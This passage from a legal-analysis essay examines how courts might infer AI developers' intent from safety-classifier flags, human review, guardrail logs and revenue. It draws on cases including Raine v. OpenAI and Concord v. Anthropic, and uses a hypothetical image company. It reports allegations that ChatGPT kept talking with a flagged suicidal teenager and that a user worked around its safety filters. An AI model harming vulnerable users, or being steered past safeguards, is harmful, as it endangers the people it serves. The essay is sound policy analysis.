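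A high share of one kind of use can still be misleading evidence of intent if it appears suddenly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimates imply that about 65% of the images Grok generated in 11 days around New Year were sexualized. That is far too many to call a marginal use, but a craze can spread before a company has decided anything about it. The company's response after it has seen the figures is better evidence of its purpose.

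### Sugar, yeast and morphine

American courts have long considered what a seller's knowledge proves. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), merchants had supplied sugar, yeast and cans to people who ran illegal distilleries. The Supreme Court held that selling ordinary goods, even knowing that the buyers would use them illegally, did not by itself make the merchants members of the distillers' conspiracy.

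Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld a mail-order drug company's conviction for conspiring with a doctor in a small South Carolina town. The doctor bought morphine from the company and supplied it to others illegally. Federal officials had warned the company that an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By late 1939, it was sending this doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It had also encouraged large orders with discounts.

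The justices noted that morphine, unlike sugar, is a restricted and dangerous product, so its seller has more reason to notice a suspicious order. No ordinary medical practice could explain the quantities, and the company had promoted bulk sales instead of just filling orders. The justices concluded that this was "informed and interested cooperation", which goes beyond knowledge and indifference.

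In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California appeals court applied these decisions to a service. Lauria ran a telephone answering business and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. The court held that this knowledge was not enough to prove he had conspired with them. It said a court may infer a supplier's intent from knowledge if the supplier has a stake in the crime (for instance, by charging criminals more), if the service has no lawful use, or if the volume of business is far out of proportion to lawful demand. It also suggested that knowledge alone might be enough for some very serious crimes.

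Ordinary access to a chatbot is more like sugar than morphine, but a developer can notice abnormal volumes much more easily than a grocer can. Suppose a typical Larkfield customer makes 30 images a month, while one account makes 40,000, nearly all of them sexual and based on photographs from social media. The volume gives Larkfield good reason to look at the account. If an account manager looks, sees what the customer is making and offers a discount on the next 100,000 images, Larkfield is in much the same position as the drug company.

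### The flagged messages in *Raine*

Adam Raine, a Californian high-school student, died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. The *First Amended Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, 2025), filed by his parents' lawyers, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in his ChatGPT conversations for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT had recorded his age, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him.

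A single flag would be weak evidence that a user is at risk. The complaint cites OpenAI documentation that puts the accuracy of its self-harm detection at up to 99.8%. OpenAI estimated that only about 0.05% of messages, or 500 in every million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a classifier is right about 99.8% of the messages with these signs and 99.8% of those without, it will catch 499 of those 500 and wrongly flag about 2,000 others. Only about one in five flagged messages would actually contain the signs. OpenAI makes the same general point by comparing its system to a test for a rare disease.

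Hundreds of flags on one account are much stronger evidence, because random errors rarely cluster on a single user. The flags could still have an innocent explanation, such as a novelist writing about suicide, but a person who read the conversations could usually tell. A court would also have to establish when OpenAI's systems produced these scores and whether anyone saw them. If no employee did, the court would have to decide whether a company knows what only its software has recorded.

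If the family proves the counts, continued service after so many flags could mean that OpenAI wanted the conversations to continue, that it did not care enough to intervene, or that its system failed.

Some of the alleged facts suggest that the monitoring system failed to detect risk. According to the complaint, it scored a photograph that Adam uploaded on the day he died at 0% for self-harm risk. The system performed terribly, but because it gave no warning about the photograph, it is hard to accuse the company of ignoring one.

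The family's best evidence of indifference is the complaint's allegation that ChatGPT automatically refused requests for copyrighted text, which would mean OpenAI knew how to stop a conversation when it wanted to. This comparison is weaker than the similar one Cox's critics made, because refusing to reproduce a book does the user little harm, while ending a conversation with a suicidal person might leave him more alone. A company could sincerely think it safer to keep talking. It would be harder to explain why nobody reviewed an account with 20 flags a week.

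The lawyers cite changes OpenAI made to its rules for the model as evidence of purpose. They allege that in May 2024, to keep people engaged, OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one to give users space "to feel heard and understood". Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *TIME* that the amended complaint changed the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. Proving this motive would be damning, but it would show only that OpenAI wanted long conversations, not that it wanted anyone to use ChatGPT to plan a suicide.

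OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It said that the chatbot had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Insurance Journal, 2025). It also argued that he had worked around the safety filters and repeatedly disguised his intentions (The Decoder, *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). In its filing, OpenAI blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product (quoted in Futurism).

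The claim that the use was unintended is plausible, because a company that wanted such conversations would hardly train its model to refer people to crisis resources. The claim that it was unforeseeable is much weaker, since a company does not build a self-harm classifier for a use it cannot foresee. The 100 referrals also suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger, which helps the family prove that the risk was apparent.

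Records of what happened after a flag can help distinguish the three explanations. The table applies each explanation to a Larkfield customer who makes sexual images of classmates.

| What happens after the flag | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Nobody sees it, because Larkfield reviews only higher scores | An imperfect system, or carelessness if Larkfield knew the threshold was too high |
| A reviewer looks and mistakes the classmates for invented characters | An honest error |
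| Flags pile up for months because Larkfield won't hire reviewers | Indifference |
| A reviewer recommends a ban and a manager refuses because the customer spends a lot | Willingness to profit from the use, and some evidence of purpose |
| A manager who has seen the images gives the account a higher limit | Strong evidence of purpose |

*Raine* is one of many such cases. Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court is handling coordinated claims that ChatGPT guided people to suicide or self-harm, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

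### When a person has reviewed the account

Human review removes much of the doubt about whether the company knew. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a young person in British Columbia for "gun violence activity and planning", and the company deactivated it. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* that seven victims' families sued in April and 30 people who were at the school sued in September. They accuse OpenAI of failing to alert the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting.

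About a dozen employees had debated what to do about the account, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized by The Standard. Some wanted to alert the authorities, but company leaders decided the messages did not meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". The September complaints allege that executives responsible for public relations overruled the safety team. OpenAI says this is false and that public relations played no part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized for not alerting the police.

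The debate is strong evidence that OpenAI knew about a possible danger. But OpenAI banned the account, which is close to the opposite of encouraging the user. Failing to call the police would hardly meet the *Taamneh* standard for aiding and abetting, even if the motive was to avoid bad publicity. The alleged facts fit a negligence claim better, if the court finds that OpenAI had a duty to protect the victims.

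In another case, a woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, saying her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT while stalking her. Her complaint alleges that an automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 for activity involving "mass casualty weapons", and that a human reviewer judged this a mistake and reinstated the account the next day, although the conversations named people he was targeting. OpenAI said it first learned of the situation on 8 April and suspended the account that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked.

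If the allegation is true, OpenAI continued to serve a user after an employee had read the user's messages, which is worse for the company than a flag no one read. But a reviewer who believes, even carelessly, that an alarm was false does not intend to help a stalker. The case for purpose would be stronger if the reviewer had recognized the threats and restored the account anyway.

Developers deny having specific knowledge when no one reviewed an account. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it had no means of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A claimant can answer that OpenAI had the messages on its servers, but a company can store a message without understanding it, especially when it receives billions of others.

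State attorneys general can use monitoring records without proving that a developer acted with purpose or knew about a particular user. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. To support that allegation, the states can compare what OpenAI told parents with what its own systems and staff were reporting.

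### When a safeguard becomes evidence

In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, music publishers alleged that people had got Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics, and they cited the company's safeguards as evidence that it knew about the infringement. Judge Eumi Lee dismissed their secondary infringement claims in March 2025, then allowed an amended version to proceed that October. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* explains that the amended claims relied on "guardrails" that analysed users' prompts and Claude's answers. The publishers said these alerted Anthropic when Claude produced their lyrics, and Lee found it plausible that Anthropic therefore knew of specific infringements.

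The publishers also alleged that Anthropic knew every time someone triggered a guardrail, and that it had studied users' attempts to get lyrics anyway, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* (2025). A record of a blocked request shows that somebody tried and failed to get the lyrics, but only a record of lyrics that got through shows that Anthropic knew about a possible infringement. Building the guardrail is also evidence that Anthropic did not want to supply the lyrics.

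The publishers dropped their secondary claims after *Cox*, under which knowledge alone is not enough, so no court will decide in this case whether the guardrails proved knowledge. But plaintiffs can still make that argument wherever knowledge matters, including in negligence cases and claims for punitive damages. The argument worries developers because it seems to penalize careful companies, whose monitoring produces evidence against them, while a rival that monitors nothing can say it didn't know.

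The doctrine of wilful blindness partly solves this problem. In *Global-Tech*, the Supreme Court said that people who "know enough to blind themselves to direct proof of critical facts" in effect know those facts (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss*). Larkfield would therefore gain little by switching off its classifier because the reports were alarming. But the doctrine does not cover a company that never built a classifier because it did not think about the risk. Courts can hold that company to an objective standard instead. In November 2025, Judge McMahon, hearing publishers' claims against the AI company Cohere, held that a contributory infringement claim needed only allegations that Cohere knew or had "reason to know" of infringement. *Cox* has since undermined that standard in copyright law, but courts in negligence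 cases still consider what a reasonable company would have discovered.

*Grecco*, the photographer's case against Twitter, tests how far specific knowledge can still matter in copyright. The court let his claims over more than 100 ignored notices proceed. Frankfurt Kurnit reads the ruling as provisionally establishing that *Cox* does not protect wilful blindness to specific infringement. That reading is doubtful because wilful blindness only substitutes for knowledge, which is not enough under *Cox*, and Twitter was not blind if it received the notices.

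Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also gives developers some protection by limiting the use of later safety improvements as proof of fault. The rule encourages companies to fix dangers without fearing that a jury will treat the repair as a confession. A judge may still admit evidence of a repair for other purposes, such as proving that it was feasible if the company disputes that.

Rule 407 does not solve the problem in *Concord*. If Larkfield adds a filter in May, the rule generally stops someone harmed in April from using the filter to prove fault, but someone harmed in June can use it, along with every alert it has produced since May. State rules may also be narrower. California has a similar rule, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974) that it does not apply to strict liability claims, which the Raines have also brought. OpenAI announced parental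 controls and alerts for parents after the Raines sued, so a jury might hear about the new controls on one claim and have to disregard them on another.

Legislators could go further with a safe harbour. Congress did this for online services in 1996, after a New York court treated Prodigy, an early internet company, as the publisher of its users' posts partly because it moderated them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, so moderating no longer exposes them to more liability than doing nothing. It is disputed whether the section covers text generated by a company's own model. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, a safe harbour that would reward disclosure rather than monitoring. It would protect AI developers from some civil claims about professionals' use of their products if the developers published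 specified documentation.

A safe harbour for monitoring should depend on what the developer does with the results. It could bar claimants from using the existence of a classifier or its automatic alerts to prove purpose, as long as the company reviewed serious alerts within a reasonable time. A manager's decision to ignore those alerts would remain admissible. Without the review requirement, a developer could monitor a harmful use closely, profit from it, and still claim protection.

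### Privacy and court orders for chat logs

A developer could learn more about its users by reading more of their conversations, but most of those users have done nothing wrong. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and crimes committed against them. European data protection law requires a company to have a lawful basis for using such information and to keep it no longer than necessary. Deleting conversations after 30 days is therefore weak evidence that a company wants to stay ignorant, particularly if the policy applies to every customer. Deleting one customer's conversations the day after a complaint is much more suspicious.

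Courts can also require a company to keep and disclose user conversations. In the copyright cases against OpenAI in New York, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises. Its ongoing duty to preserve logs ended that September. In November, Wang ordered it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

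A sample like this is better evidence of ordinary use than examples that claimants produce themselves. In the Cohere case, publishers relied on 75 outputs that their own investigators obtained. McMahon accepted these at an early stage, but ChatGPT Is Eating the World argues that they would prove much less at trial if only a skilled investigator using adversarial techniques could get them. Real logs can show whether customers also get such outputs. In a random sample of 20 million conversations, a use that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 2,000 times. A use that occurs once in 10 million would appear only about twice on average, and could easily be missing.

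Removing names does not always protect people, because a conversation may reveal who wrote it. A narrower order is sometimes enough. In the stalking case, the judge told OpenAI to give the woman's lawyers the logs of one user. In *Raine*, OpenAI submitted the full conversations under seal, so that the court could read them without making them public.

These records mostly show what customers wanted, so a claimant trying to infer what the developer wanted also needs to know who at the company saw the figures, and when. For example, a chart of Larkfield's most common uses becomes evidence about Larkfield itself once it appears in the slides for a directors' meeting.

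### Money from a harmful use

Almost every company earns money from customers who misuse its product, so that income alone proves little. Cox's subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed copyright. In *Concord*, by contrast, the publishers alleged that Anthropic was paid each time a customer's software requested their lyrics and again when Claude supplied them. Judge Lee held that this allegation was enough, at that stage, to plead the direct financial benefit element of vicarious liability, which does not require intent.

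A developer paid per request has a stronger motive to tolerate a harmful use, but it is paid for harmless requests too. If Larkfield charges two cents for every image, it earns the same from a birthday card as from a sexual image of a classmate. Charging more for the sexual images would be stronger evidence of intent, because a company that sets a special price has noticed the use and decided to profit from it. In *Lauria*, the court gave inflated charges as an example of a supplier's stake in a crime.

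How much the developer depends on the revenue also matters. Suppose the accounts that Larkfield has flagged for sexual images of real people are 0.5% of its customers but bring in 30% of its income. Larkfield then has a strong reason to keep them, and a claim that it never noticed is hard to believe. The figures still don't prove purpose, because the company may have been about to close the accounts.

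A record showing that managers considered the income from these customers is more revealing. Suppose an investigator starts with a 10% probability that Larkfield wants these customers, then finds a forecast that includes income from the flagged accounts for the following year. If 40% of companies with that aim would produce such a forecast, and 2% of companies without it would, the probability rises to about 69%. The 2% allows for an analyst who projected all of the company's income without checking where it came from.

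If Larkfield instead closes the accounts and gives up the 30%, that is some of the best evidence it could offer that it did not want the use. But a company that gives up the income a week after discovering its source deserves more credit than one that collects it for a year and stops when a regulator contacts it.
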